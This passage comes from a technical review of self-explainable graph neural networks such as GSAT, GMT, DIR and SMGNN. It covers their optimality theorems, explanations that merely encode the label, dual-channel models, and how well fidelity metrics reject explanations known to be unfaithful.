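Both versions of GMT had higher average AUCs than LRI-Bernoulli on all four point-cloud datasets. GMT-lin did best on three, including SynMol, where it scored 96.2% against 93.9% for GMT-sam and 89.2% for LRI. It also had a higher AUC than GMT-sam on Spurious-Motif at b = 0.9 with GIN. These results are hard to reconcile with the theory, because GMT-lin is not guaranteed to match the expected output in these non-linear networks. The paper reports the size of the gap for GSAT but not for GMT-lin, so readers cannot check whether a smaller gap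 goes with a better explanation.

### Later tests of GMT

*MetaGMT* (Bhattacharya, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) reports that GMT can still produce explanations based on spurious correlations and proposes a change to its training. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* fine-tunes GSAT and does not average over sampled subgraphs. On Spurious-Motif with GIN, the fine-tuned GSAT's AUC was within about a point of GMT-sam's at b = 0.5 and b = 0.7 and more than six points higher at b = 0.9. Its accuracies at those three values of b were 54.1%, 49.2% and 42.5%, all lower than GMT-sam's. The figures for the two methods come from separate papers because the self-reflection experiments did not include GMT.

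A more basic problem is that an accurate model can display an unrelated subgraph. Azzolin and colleagues' proof of this also covers GMT-lin, which has the same training objective as GSAT. The displayed nodes can even be ones that occur in every graph and therefore carry no information about the label. Azzolin and colleagues did not include GMT in their experiments, so they showed that the failure is possible but did not estimate how often it happens.

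An explanation can leave out the evidence that determined the label even when the soft mask's output matches the expected output over sampled subgraphs. Suppose that every molecule in a data set contains a carbon–carbon bond and a carbon–oxygen bond. The extractor receives the whole molecule, predicts its label, and keeps only the carbon–carbon bond if the molecule is mutagenic and only the carbon–oxygen bond if it is harmless. The predictor learns to infer the label from which bond is kept. Every probability is 0 or 1, so the soft graph and the sampled graphs are identical and the gap between their outputs is zero. Switching the mask from one bond to the other flips the prediction, so the model also appears sensitive to its explanation, even though the evidence for the label lies elsewhere in the molecule. Azzolin and colleagues tested counterfactual fidelity on explanations they knew to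 be unfaithful and found that it offers only partial protection against this problem.

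## Whether the best-scoring subgraph is the one the model used

SIB and GSAT both search for the subgraph with the highest value of I(G_S;Y) − β I(G_S;G). Miao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the pattern that determines the label reaches the highest possible value. They conclude that GSAT can remove spurious correlations and guarantees interpretability. Their short proof can also be used to work out which other subgraphs reach the highest value.

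### GSAT's optimality theorem

Theorem 4.1 of the GSAT paper assumes that every graph contains a pattern G_S* such that

Y = f(G_S*) + ε

where ε is noise that does not depend on the graph. The function f must be invertible, which means that two different patterns never give the same value. Then, for any β from 0 to 1, selecting G_S* maximises the objective.

The proof rewrites the objective as

I(G_S;Y) − β I(G_S;G) = (1 − β) I(G;Y) − (1 − β) I(G;Y|G_S) − β I(G;G_S|Y)

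The first term on the right is the same for every selection. I(G;Y|G_S) measures what the rest of the graph adds about the label, and I(G;G_S|Y) measures what the subgraph reveals about the graph apart from the label. Neither can be negative, so no selection scores above (1 − β) I(G;Y), and a selection reaches this ceiling if both are zero. For G_S*, I(G;Y|G_S) is zero because the label depends only on G_S* and the noise. I(G;G_S|Y) is also zero, because inverting f recovers G_S* from the label.

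Spurious-Motif, where the base graph misleads the model during training, is the natural place to try this out. At b = 0.9, counting only the type of motif and the type of base, the quantities in bits are:

| Selection | I(G_S;Y) | I(G_S;G) | Score at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.27 |
| Base | 1.02 | 1.585 | 0.70 |
| Motif and base | 1.585 | 2.15 | 1.15 |

The motif scores highest, as the theorem predicts. Without the compression term, the motif alone would tie with the motif and base together.

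The theorem allows for noise, but its proof fails when there is any. Suppose two patterns are equally common, one for each label, and one label in ten is wrong at random. The pattern then carries 0.531 bits of information about the label and one bit about the graph, and the objective subtracts β times the second from the first. At β = 0.6, selecting the pattern scores −0.07, while selecting nothing scores 0. The proof fails because the noise is independent of the graph but not once the label is known. A wrong label occurs with the other pattern, so the label no longer identifies the pattern. This makes no difference on synthetic data with exact labels, but it could on laboratory measurements.

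### Two causes for one label

Invertibility is a stronger assumption than it looks, because it rules out tasks in which two different patterns lead to the same label. Suppose that half of all molecules are positive, equally often because of an NO2 group or an NH2 group, and that all molecules contain a carbon–carbon bond and a carbon–hydrogen bond. Compare an extractor that shows the responsible group with one that uses the two ordinary bonds as a code:

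| What the extractor shows | I(G_S;Y) | I(G_S;G) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO2, NH2 or, in negative molecules, nothing | 1 bit | 1.5 bits | 1 − 1.5β |
| A carbon–carbon bond if positive, a carbon–hydrogen bond if negative | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 − β |

As in the earlier SIB example, where a bare nitrogen atom scored higher than the whole group, the true pattern is penalized for carrying half a bit of information that the label does not need. Unlike the nitrogen, which was part of the group, the two bonds in the code have nothing to do with the label, yet they reach the maximum score of 1 − β. Mutag, a standard test set, violates the assumption because its annotations list both NO2 and NH2 as causes.

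If NO2 were the only cause, f would be invertible and the theorem would hold. Selecting NO2 in positive molecules and nothing in negative ones would then score 1 − β, the same as the code. Under the theorem, G_S* is a maximiser, but it need not be the only one. For noise-free labels and β strictly between 0 and 1, a deterministic selection reaches the maximum score whenever the label determines the selected subgraph and the subgraph determines the label. Mutual information depends only on how often each subgraph and label occur together, so the objective can't distinguish a subgraph that causes the label from one that the extractor uses to encode it.

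### Accuracy on Spurious-Motif

Spurious-Motif meets the theorem's conditions, since each label has one motif and there is no noise. If GSAT found the motif and predicted from it, its accuracy would not depend on b. Guessing among the three classes gives an accuracy of 33%. Miao and colleagues measured the following accuracies, in per cent, with GIN as the network.

| Method | Accuracy, b = 0.5 | Accuracy, b = 0.7 | Accuracy, b = 0.9 | Interpretation AUC, b = 0.9 |
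|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GIN | 39.9 | 39.0 | 38.6 | – |
| GSAT | 52.7 | 49.1 | 44.2 | 72.0 |
| GSAT without its penalty | 46.0 | 49.7 | 49.8 | 66.3 |
| GSAT, pre-trained | 46.6 | 41.3 | 39.7 | 83.6 |
| SIB | 54.4 | 48.5 | 46.2 | 47.3 |

GSAT beats the plain network at every b. But a model would get 44.2% by recognising the motif in about one graph in six and guessing on the rest, and the fall from 52.7% suggests that the base still misleads GSAT. The penalty is the part of GSAT that should remove the spurious correlation, yet at b = 0.9 accuracy is 5.6 points higher without it. With ten seeds and a standard deviation of about 5.5 points for each version, that gap is a little over two standard errors, so it may partly be luck. With PNA at b = 0.9, GSAT does better with the penalty (57.0%) than without it (53.9%), but plain PNA does better than either, at 61.4%.

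The last column is more troubling for anyone who reads explanations, because a method that highlights the motif well evidently need not predict well, or vice versa. The pre-trained version highlights the motif best but predicts little better than plain GIN, while SIB has the second-highest accuracy even though it ranks edges no better than chance.

None of this contradicts the theorem, which assumes exact mutual information and a perfect search. GSAT minimises a bound by gradient descent, and a network may well learn the base first because the base alone is enough to classify 90% of the training graphs correctly.

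The evidence for Miao and colleagues' claim is better in a second comparison, with methods designed to resist spurious correlations. One of them, DIR (from *Discovering invariant rationales for graph neural networks*), keeps a fixed share of each graph as the explanation. During training it repeatedly splits graphs into pieces and assembles new graphs from them. The idea is causal: an explanation that contains the real cause should predict the label whatever surrounds it. Using the same network as DIR's creators, and their published figures for the other methods, the accuracies were:

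| Method | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.7 | 38.9 | 33.6 |
| DIR | 45.5 | 43.4 | 39.9 |
| GSAT | 53.3 | 56.5 | 53.1 |
| GSAT, pre-trained | 43.3 | 42.5 | 45.8 |

Here GSAT's accuracy hardly changes with b, as the theory predicts, and GSAT doesn't need reassembled graphs. Its explanations are less impressive, since only 42% of its five highest-scoring edges belonged to the motif at b = 0.9, compared with 19% for DIR.

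### Explanations that only signal the label

Azzolin and colleagues proved in 2026 that the code made of two ordinary bonds is possible under real training losses as well as the abstract objective, including those of GSAT, LRI, GMT-lin, CAL and SMGNN. CAL is another model with a causal motivation, and SMGNN is a self-explainable GNN that penalises the share of nodes it keeps.

The theorem assumes that every graph contains an anchor set, which has one node for each class. If the extractor marks the node assigned to the label and the predictor reads the label from the marked node, the model reaches the lowest possible expected loss.

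Azzolin and colleagues illustrate it with a data set called RBGV. Each graph has at most 100 red and blue nodes in total, joined at random, plus one green and one violet node with no edges. The label is positive if blue nodes outnumber red ones. Take a graph with 60 blue and 40 red nodes:

1. The extractor runs its GNN on the whole graph and finds that blue is in the majority.
2. It gives the violet node a score of 1 and every other node the background value r. If red had been at least as common, it would have marked the green node instead.
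3. The predictor subtracts the green node's score from the violet node's. At r = 0.3, the value used for GSAT on this data, the difference is 0.7. Multiplying it by 20 and applying a sigmoid gives a probability above 99.999% for the positive class.

The cross-entropy is nearly zero, and larger multipliers bring it arbitrarily close to zero. GSAT's penalty for the single marked node is log(1/0.3) = 1.20 nats before weighting, the lowest possible for an explanation with at least one node. Marking all 100 red and blue nodes, which the model needed, would raise the penalty to 120 nats.

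The user sees that the model has perfect accuracy and is shown a violet node as the reason for its prediction. The node cannot be the reason, because a model given only the fact that a graph contains a violet node would do no better than chance. An equally good model could also use green for positive graphs and violet for negative ones. With ten classes and ten such nodes, there would be 3.6 million equally good ways to match nodes to classes.

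In the proof for GSAT, the predictor compares the scores themselves, but during training it receives random draws. If the draws were hard, with every weight either 0 or 1, the green node would be kept in 30% of them when violet is the signal. The predictor could not identify the signal in those draws, which would add about 0.21 nats to the loss. GSAT's fractional draws avoid this problem in the ideal case, because a node with a probability of 1 always gets a weight of exactly 1 and every other node gets less.

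A second theorem in the same paper extends the result from single nodes that occur in every graph to subgraphs, and each graph needs to contain only one of the subgraphs reserved for its class. If none of these subgraphs is larger than the true explanation, showing them gives a loss at least as low as showing the true explanation. Suppose a molecule is mutagenic because of an NO2 group, which has three atoms. At r = 0.7, marking the group adds 1.07 nats to the loss, and marking one carbon adds 0.36. If a single carbon signals "mutagenic" and a single hydrogen signals "harmless", marking the carbon gives a lower loss than marking the group.

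A post-hoc explainer like GNNExplainer is less able to do this, because the code works only if the predictor learns to decode it, and the explainer doesn't change the model. Someone training a self-explainable model can also deliberately make it produce such explanations, usually with little loss of accuracy.

### How the code gets past CAL

CAL was built to separate causes from coincidences, so its place in the theorem is a surprise. According to Azzolin and colleagues' description, it splits each graph into an explanation and a remainder and trains three classifiers:

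- One predicts the label from the explanation.
- One receives the remainder and has to give every class the same probability.
- One receives the explanation's representation added to the remainder of a randomly chosen other graph, and has to predict the label that belongs to the explanation.

When a graph is explained by a violet node, the remainder contains all the red and blue nodes and therefore all the information about the label. The classifier for the remainder should reveal this, but it is trained only to give undecided outputs, which it can do by turning every remainder into a vector of zeros. Adding zeros to the explanation changes nothing, so the third classifier's task is easy too, and all three losses can reach their minimum. CAL has no penalty on size in this formulation, so a label code and the true explanation score equally well.

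Some text classification models use a stricter check, an adversary trained to predict the label from the remainder while the extractor is trained to prevent it. On RBGV, the adversary would succeed immediately and force the extractor to include red and blue nodes. Azzolin and colleagues object that this method also rewards large explanations with redundant and spurious parts. They consider DIR to have a similar safeguard, but it still produced label codes in their experiments.

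Another proposal from outside graph learning is to train the predictor on random parts of the input, so that it learns what each part implies. This causes problems when the label depends on counting nodes. For example, if the label is the majority colour, a graph with three blue nodes and two red ones is labelled blue. If each node is kept with probability 0.5, blue is still in the majority in exactly half of the resulting graphs. On the other half, the predictor would be trained with a wrong label.

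### What ordinary training produces

Gradient descent may not reach the best possible solution that a theorem describes, so Azzolin and colleagues trained GSAT, DIR and SMGNN with their normal losses, choosing settings that favour small explanations as long as accuracy held up. They used images of digits, molecules labelled for mutagenicity, RBGV, and SST2P, a set of short texts labelled by sentiment. They added one comma and one full stop to every text as separate nodes, so that neither could indicate the sentiment.

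They then removed parts of the graph outside each explanation and rejected the explanation if any removal changed the prediction or made it very uncertain. The last column of the table describes examples from individual training runs.

| Data set | Model | Accuracy (%) | Explanations rejected (%) | What the explanations showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | One red node or one blue node |
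| RBGV | DIR | 98.0 | 70.2 | The violet node for negative graphs, about one blue node for positive ones |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | The green and violet nodes for negative graphs, nothing for positive ones |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | The digit and some background |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | Background |
| Molecules | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | Mostly carbon and nitrogen atoms |
| Molecules | SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | Mostly carbon and hydrogen atoms |
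| SST2P | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | The whole text |
| SST2P | DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | Comma and full stop for negative texts, often filler words for positive ones |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | Words with emotional content |

(DIR is missing for digits and molecules because it predicted too badly there, with accuracies of 20% and 54%.)

The clearest results are on RBGV, where Azzolin and colleagues made DIR keep only 1% of the nodes instead of 50%, and its accuracy fell by about two points. One node out of 100 cannot show which colour is more common, so DIR must encode the answer in its choice of node. SMGNN used an even simpler signal, giving positive graphs an empty explanation. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that an explanation is never empty.

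GSAT did not use the green and violet nodes in the run that the paper describes. It showed roughly one blue node for positive graphs and one red node for negative ones, which looks sensible but doesn't show that the model had to take all the other nodes into account. GSAT explained digits well, with an interpretation AUC of 82.5%, compared with 43.2% (standard deviation 18.5 points) for SMGNN. On the texts, GSAT's scores were all close to 1. Such an explanation is uninformative, but it passes the test because nothing is left to remove.

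It's hard to estimate from these figures how often label codes occur. A rejected explanation has left out something the model used, but what it includes may still be relevant, as with GSAT's single blue node. The settings also favoured small explanations, and RBGV and SST2P contain convenient markers for encoding labels. The digits and molecules don't, yet SMGNN still highlighted background there, while classifying 87% of the digits correctly. Azzolin and colleagues see no conflict between the good cases and their theorem, which shows only that some of the best-scoring solutions are bad. They worry that the user can't control which solution training finds.

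They acknowledge that the theorem assumes a hard extractor, whose scores are all either 1 or the background value, and defend the assumption by saying that designers aim for this anyway. The proofs concern labels for whole graphs, but they argue that the problem also affects labels for nodes. In a seminar in May 2026, Azzolin and colleagues extended the claim to graph transformers, a related family of models.

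### Which tasks a small subgraph can explain

GSAT's single blue node points to a different problem, one that would remain even without codes. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, the 2025 analysis by Azzolin and colleagues, assumes that the predictor applies the true rule to whatever subgraph it receives. Under this assumption, the violet node can't signal a positive graph, because on its own it has no blue or red nodes and the true rule labels it negative. A single blue node is still allowed, because it has more blue nodes than red and the rule labels it positive.

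Under this assumption, as the analysis of GSAT's penalty showed, the best solution is the smallest subgraph that keeps the label. The paper calls it a trivial explanation. The alternative from formal logic is a prime implicant explanation. It must keep the label no matter which other parts of the graph one adds back, and no smaller part of it may do the same. The two can be very different, as these rules for a positive label show:

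| Rule | Trivial explanation | Prime implicant explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The graph has an edge | Any one edge | Any one edge |
| Every node has an edge | Any one edge | A set of edges that reaches every node |
| Blue outnumbers red (60 to 40) | Any one blue node | Any 41 blue nodes |

The first two rules have the same trivial explanations for every graph on which they agree, so even someone who combined all of these explanations could not tell which rule the model had learned. A trivial explanation may also select the wrong node. If a graph has two joined nodes and a third that is isolated, the second rule labels it negative because of the third node. But each of the three nodes is isolated when taken alone and keeps the negative label, so a trivial explanation may select one of the joined nodes instead.

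Azzolin and colleagues prove that if a rule depends only on whether certain nodes and edges exist somewhere in the graph, a trivial explanation of a positive graph is also a prime implicant. If the rule is "contains a house", the smallest subgraph that keeps the label is a house motif, and adding to it cannot change the label. This supports using GSAT and similar models for functional groups and for most of the synthetic test sets.

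The result doesn't cover negative graphs. The smallest part of a harmless molecule that is still harmless can be any single atom, because the absence of a group has no location. The result also needs care when the rule requires a missing edge, such as "two nodes are not joined". A path of three nodes satisfies this rule because its two ends are not joined. Two neighbouring nodes without the edge between them form a smaller subgraph that also satisfies it, but restoring the edge makes that subgraph fail.

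Even for motifs, a trivial explanation need not contain everything the prediction depends on. If the rule is "has an edge" and the graph has thirty edges, the explanation shows only one of them, and altering that edge doesn't change the prediction. The same happens in a molecule with two nitro groups. The paper proves that such explanations can score zero on faithfulness when faithfulness requires them to be necessary as well as sufficient.

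Azzolin and colleagues advise against training models to produce prime implicants instead. Finding one means checking the model on all possible subgraphs, and the result can grow with the graph. For example, a list of 41 blue nodes may be a correct explanation, but hardly anyone would infer from it that the model checks whether most nodes are blue.

### A second channel for simple rules

The proposed remedy is a dual-channel GNN, which combines an ordinary self-explainable GNN with a small model that people can read directly, so that a subgraph doesn't have to express everything. In the experiments, the small model is linear. It adds up the features of all nodes, multiplies the totals by learned weights and applies a sigmoid. With a weight of +1 for blue and −1 for red, a graph with 60 blue and 40 red nodes gives +20 before the sigmoid, and the weights show the rule. A third component, a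 small network, learns whether to rely on one channel or both. Training gradually pushes each channel's output towards 0 or 1, so that the channels can't pass on finer information.

Azzolin and colleagues tested whether the model chooses sensibly by switching off one channel at a time. These are accuracies in per cent for the version built on GSAT:

| Task | Plain GSAT | Both channels available | Channel used | Subgraph channel off | Rule channel off |
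|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which colour is more common | 99 | 100 | Rule | 100 | 50 |
| A cycle and at least two red nodes | 99 | 100 | Both | 50 | 60 |
| Which motif is present | 93 | 93 | Subgraph | 34 | 93 |

The model picked the right channel each time. On the second task, the linear model responded when there were at least two red nodes, so the subgraph channel could be used for the cycle.

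Readable rules also helped on some tests with larger graphs and unfamiliar bases. On one such test of the second task, SMGNN scored 55% by itself and 93% with the extra channel. GSAT rose from 81% to 87% on that test but fell from 87% to 86% on another. On motifs, SMGNN rose from 65% to 82% on one test and fell from 62% to 43% on the other. The paper attributes these mixed motif results to the general instability of models that aren't trained to handle unfamiliar data.

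On real data, the second channel mostly shows when a subgraph is the wrong kind of explanation. On the AIDS molecule dataset, the version built on GSAT used only the linear model, and its F1 score rose from 97% to 99%. Earlier work found that a GNN can solve this dataset perfectly from the number of atoms, so any functional group an explainer highlights there is irrelevant. For mutagenicity, the model relied on the subgraph channel, and its accuracy stayed at 79%.

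Azzolin and colleagues describe the linear model as a simple starting point and call for richer ones. The linear model can count features but cannot express a rule such as "every node has an edge". The subgraph channel is an ordinary self-explainable GNN trained with the same kind of loss, so in tasks that depend on structure it can still signal the label with an irrelevant node.

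## How faithfulness is measured and what the metrics miss

A self-explainable model can classify perfectly and still highlight a node that had nothing to do with its decision, so high accuracy is no reason to trust its explanations. Interpretation AUC, the usual score for explanations, doesn't show whether they are faithful either, because computing it doesn't involve running the model on an altered graph.

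### What interpretation AUC leaves out

AUC measures whether a method ranks the annotated edges above the others. This is evidence about the model only if the model relied on those edges, which is not always clear, according to *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer argued this point in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). As Agarwal and colleagues summarise it, the pattern the GNN learned may differ from the one in the data, and Faber and colleagues built three benchmark data sets to avoid such mismatches.

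*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the whole house motif led a GNN to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so did just its square or just its triangle. If a network looks only for the triangle, an explainer that correctly identifies this gives the triangle's three edges a score of 1 and every other edge 0. But the annotation contains all six edges of the house. Three of them score higher than every background edge and three tie with the background edges, so the AUC is only 75% even though the explanation is exactly right. The paper proposes searching for the most compact motif that a particular network responds to and using that motif as the reference.

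AUC can also overrate an explanation. Azzolin and colleagues (2026) coloured two corner patches of each digit image according to the digit, then trained GSAT and SMGNN to classify the images while presenting only the digit and its surroundings as the explanation. The explanations matched the annotation with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 99%, and classification accuracy was close to 100%. But when the researchers gave the corners the colours of a different digit, accuracy fell to 3.4% for GSAT and 0.1% for SMGNN. The models depended heavily on a feature that their explanations left out, and comparing the explanations with the annotation could not have revealed this.

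### Fidelity+ and Fidelity−

Tests of faithfulness alter the graph and run the model again. The two most common ones, as defined in *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022), are averages over many graphs of

Fidelity+ = P(ŷ | G) − P(ŷ | G without G_S)

Fidelity− = P(ŷ | G) − P(ŷ | G_S)

where ŷ is the class predicted on the full graph. A high Fidelity+ means that removing the explanation hurts the prediction, so the explanation is necessary. A Fidelity− near zero means that the explanation alone preserves the prediction, so it is sufficient.

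The node in the earlier example has three red neighbours, one blue and one grey, and the red-minus-blue network gives "more red than blue" a probability of 0.88. The last column combines the two measures with the survey's formula, 2 × Fidelity+ × (1 − Fidelity−) / (Fidelity+ + 1 − Fidelity−).

| Explanation | Probability on the explanation | Probability on the rest | Fidelity− | Fidelity+ | Combined |
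|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grey edge | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| One red edge | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Two red edges | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Three red edges | 0.95 | 0.27 | −0.07 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| All five edges | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The ranking is mostly sensible, but the full graph ties with two red edges. A full graph always has a perfect Fidelity−, so papers usually also report the size of the explanation.

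*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) uses a coarser version that records only whether the predicted class is correct before and after the change. A single red edge is perfectly sufficient by that standard, since one red neighbour is more than none, although the network counted four coloured neighbours. The paper's third measure, unfaithfulness, is 1 − exp(−KL), where KL is the divergence between the class probabilities on the full graph and on the explanation. It is 0.065 for the single red edge, so it does reflect the lost confidence. Other papers report the share of graphs whose prediction stays the same when the network is given only the explanation (the probability of sufficiency) and the share whose prediction changes when the explanation is removed (the probability of necessity).

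Papers use the names Fidelity+ and Fidelity− inconsistently, which makes their results hard to compare. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) computes Fidelity+ by emptying the graph and adding the highest-scoring elements back, which is closer to a test of sufficiency. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, also call Fidelity+ "sufficiency". *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) defines a single "fidelity", with no plus or minus, that compares the model's performance on the explanation and on the full graph, whereas the fidelity reported for SubgraphX was the drop after removing the explanation. Christiansen and colleagues define both terms in the usual way but take good Fidelity− results as a sign that explanations are necessary. Checking which part of the graph was removed is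 safer than relying on the metric's name.

### Why mutual information favours sufficiency

The term I(Y;G_S) doesn't include the rest of the graph, so the objective doesn't measure how the prediction changes when the subgraph is removed. Suppose half of all molecules have two nitro groups and are mutagenic, and the other half have none and are harmless. Showing either one group or both provides the full bit of information about the label, but GSAT's penalty on marked edges favours showing just one. Removing that group leaves the other in place, so the prediction stays the same and Fidelity+ is zero.

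*Rethinking Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Non-parametric Subgraph Matching* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares two aims. Some methods maximise the information in G_S about what the network has learned, while SubgraphX and similar methods minimise the information in what remains after removing G_S. If a molecule has two redundant nitro groups, the second aim would require removing both.

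An explanation can also be sufficient because it is far too large. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, give the example of a chat group that a model classifies as sports lovers. A sufficient explanation may include nearly everyone, even snack lovers, while a necessary one may include only a few of the sports lovers. They propose maximising the probability that the prediction holds with the explanation and changes without it. This joint probability is hard to compute, so they maximise a lower bound, the sum of the two separate probabilities minus one. If the prediction holds 90% of the time with the explanation and changes 70% of the time without it, both are true at least 60% of the time.

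Adding a test of necessity doesn't detect label codes. The predictor in such a model uses the violet node, so removing the node changes the prediction and the explanation passes. Azzolin and colleagues point out that the green node can pass both tests. In RBGV, the label is negative unless blue nodes outnumber red ones. A green node alone meets the condition for a negative label, so the extractor marks it again and the prediction stays negative. Without the green node, the predictor has no input and gives each class a probability of 50%.

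### Graphs unlike any in training

If removing part of a graph changes the prediction, the model may have lost evidence it relied on, or the remaining graph may be too unlike the training data. For example, removing the explanation from a molecule can leave disconnected fragments that resemble no training example. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) defines explanation quality in terms of information theory and shows that existing metrics often disagree with that definition because of this distribution shift.

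The paper's robust fidelity removes edges at random instead of removing the whole explanation or everything outside it. In the settings that Azzolin and colleagues adopted from the paper, the sufficiency version removes each edge outside the explanation with probability 0.9, and the necessity version removes each edge inside it with probability 0.1. For a six-edge house in a graph of 30 edges, the sufficiency version leaves an average of 2.4 background edges, so the altered graph is still very sparse. The necessity version leaves the house intact in 53% of draws. This milder alteration also makes the test weaker. On digit images, the necessity version changed the class probabilities by only 2 to 3 percentage points on average, compared with 49 to 61 for Fidelity+. Both versions leave all nodes in place, so neither can detect when a model depends on node features alone.

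*F-Fidelity* (2024) keeps the random removal but first fine-tunes the model on randomly masked inputs, so that the masked inputs in the test are more like those it was trained on. The score therefore describes a fine-tuned copy, which may use the input somewhat differently from the original model. RDT-Fidelity, which *BAGEL* uses, avoids deletion. It holds the features in the explanation fixed, varies all the others and averages the model's performance. GNNExplainer similarly replaces masked features with random draws.

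Another fix is to replace the remainder of the graph instead of deleting it. The swap metric, from *Reconsidering Faithfulness* by Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), attaches the explanation at random points to the remainder of another graph with the same label, keeping the total number of edges unchanged. Both parts of the new graph come from real graphs, but the connections between them can be unrealistic, and the new remainder brings in whatever evidence the other graph contained.

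### Self-explainable models against random subgraphs

Christiansen and colleagues asked in 2023 whether self-explainable GNNs are faithful by design. They tested GISST, which learns sparse masks over edges and features, and ProtGNN and two versions of PIGNN, which compare graphs with learned prototypes. For each explanation they also scored a random subgraph of the same size. These are some of the results, where BBBP is a set of molecules labelled by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier:

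| Data set and model | Accuracy | Fidelity−, explanation | Fidelity−, random | Fidelity+, explanation | Fidelity+, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP, PIGNN+P | 86% | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| BBBP, GISST | 87% | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| BA-2Motifs, GISST | 98% | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| BA-2Motifs, PIGNN+P | 100% | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| MUTAG (188 molecules), ProtGNN | 82% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

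PIGNN+P has the best explanations on BBBP and the worst on BA-2Motifs, where its accuracy is perfect. On BA-2Motifs, removing the explanation almost never changes the prediction, and the explanation alone does worse than a random subgraph. On MUTAG, ProtGNN's unfaithfulness score rounds to zero, but random subgraphs also score zero, so the score is not evidence that ProtGNN's explanations are faithful.

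For prototype models, Christiansen and colleagues suspect that faithfulness is lost when prototypes are translated back into nodes and edges. The prediction does follow from the prototypes, but the translation is inexact. They call their results preliminary, and they didn't test SIB or GSAT. Their insistence on a baseline is the most useful part of their work. *GInX-Eval* (2023), an evaluation designed to stay within the training distribution, includes three such reference points: random edges, the annotated explanation, and the inverted annotation, in which every important edge counts as unimportant.

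*Reconsidering Faithfulness* (2025) found that an explanation can do well on one faithfulness metric and badly on another, so the metrics are not interchangeable. It also questioned whether perfect faithfulness is a sensible goal for ordinary GNNs. If a network gives a different output for every different graph, any change outside the explanation alters the output at least slightly. Only the whole graph is then perfectly sufficient, and it is useless as an explanation. Self-explainable models can avoid this problem because their predictor is supposed to ignore whatever the extractor left out.

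A separate 2025 experiment supports the idea that some unfaithfulness arises from using subgraphs to express rules they are poorly suited to. Azzolin and colleagues measured the faithfulness of their dual-channel models, which pair a self-explainable GNN with a readable linear rule. On the task that combined a cycle with a count of red nodes, the extra channel made explanations considerably more faithful, in one setting by almost a factor of ten. It brought no clear gain on a pure motif task, where the linear rule has nothing to contribute.

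### A benchmark of explanations known to be unfaithful

Researchers had mostly checked these metrics against annotations or against progressively randomised explanations. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022), for example, reports that its combined score for necessity and sufficiency correlates strongly with how well explanations match the annotations. This correlation supports the score only if the models used the annotated parts, the same assumption that undermines AUC. Neither check shows whether a metric would reject an explanation known to be false.

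Azzolin and colleagues therefore manufactured false explanations. They trained GSAT, DIR and SMGNN to classify graphs while pushing the scores of certain chosen nodes to 1 and all other scores to 0, and they switched off the models' usual penalties. The chosen nodes were useless as evidence but could encode the label:

- In RBGV, the models displayed the green node for one class and the violet node for the other.
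- For digits, they displayed two background patches whose position depended on the digit.
- For molecules in MUTAG (the set of 4,337), they displayed hydrogen atoms for one class and carbon atoms for the other.
- For the short texts of SST2P, they displayed a comma or a full stop.

In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and data set, the displayed nodes matched the chosen ones with an F1 score of at least 92%. The exception was SMGNN on SST2P, where the test texts differ from the training texts. Accuracy stayed within about two points of normal training in ten combinations and rose in the other two. DIR's accuracy on digits rose from 42% to 95%, so encoding the label can make a task easier to learn.

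The test simulates an auditor who receives explanations from a company and rejects the bad ones. With a sufficiency metric, the auditor rejects an explanation if any permitted alteration changes the predicted class or brings the class probabilities close to even, such as between 0.4 and 0.6 with two classes. With a necessity metric, the auditor rejects it if the prediction stays the same. Metrics that sample their alterations draw 50 per graph. Every explanation here is false, so a good metric should lead the auditor to reject as many as possible. The table gives the range of rejection rates over the three models, in per cent.

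| Metric | RBGV | Digits | MUTAG | SST2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity− | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Fidelity+ | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Swapped remainder | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Removing some explanation edges | – | 44–55 | 53–57 | – |
| Counterfactual fidelity | 5–50 | 91–95 | 55–69 | 23–42 |
| Robust Fidelity− | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Robust Fidelity+ | – | 61–75 | 61–65 | – |
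| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

(Dashes mark cases where the explanation has no edges to remove. Counterfactual fidelity perturbs the model's scores rather than the graph. EST is the researchers' own metric.)

The near-zero rates have simple causes. The swap metric takes the new remainder from a graph with the same label, so a violet node that signals "more blue" is placed in another graph with more blue nodes than red. The extractor marks violet again and the prediction doesn't change. Robust Fidelity− removes only edges, which don't affect the colour count. Fidelity+ fails on MUTAG because the predictor depends on the code and removing every carbon atom leaves little of the molecule.

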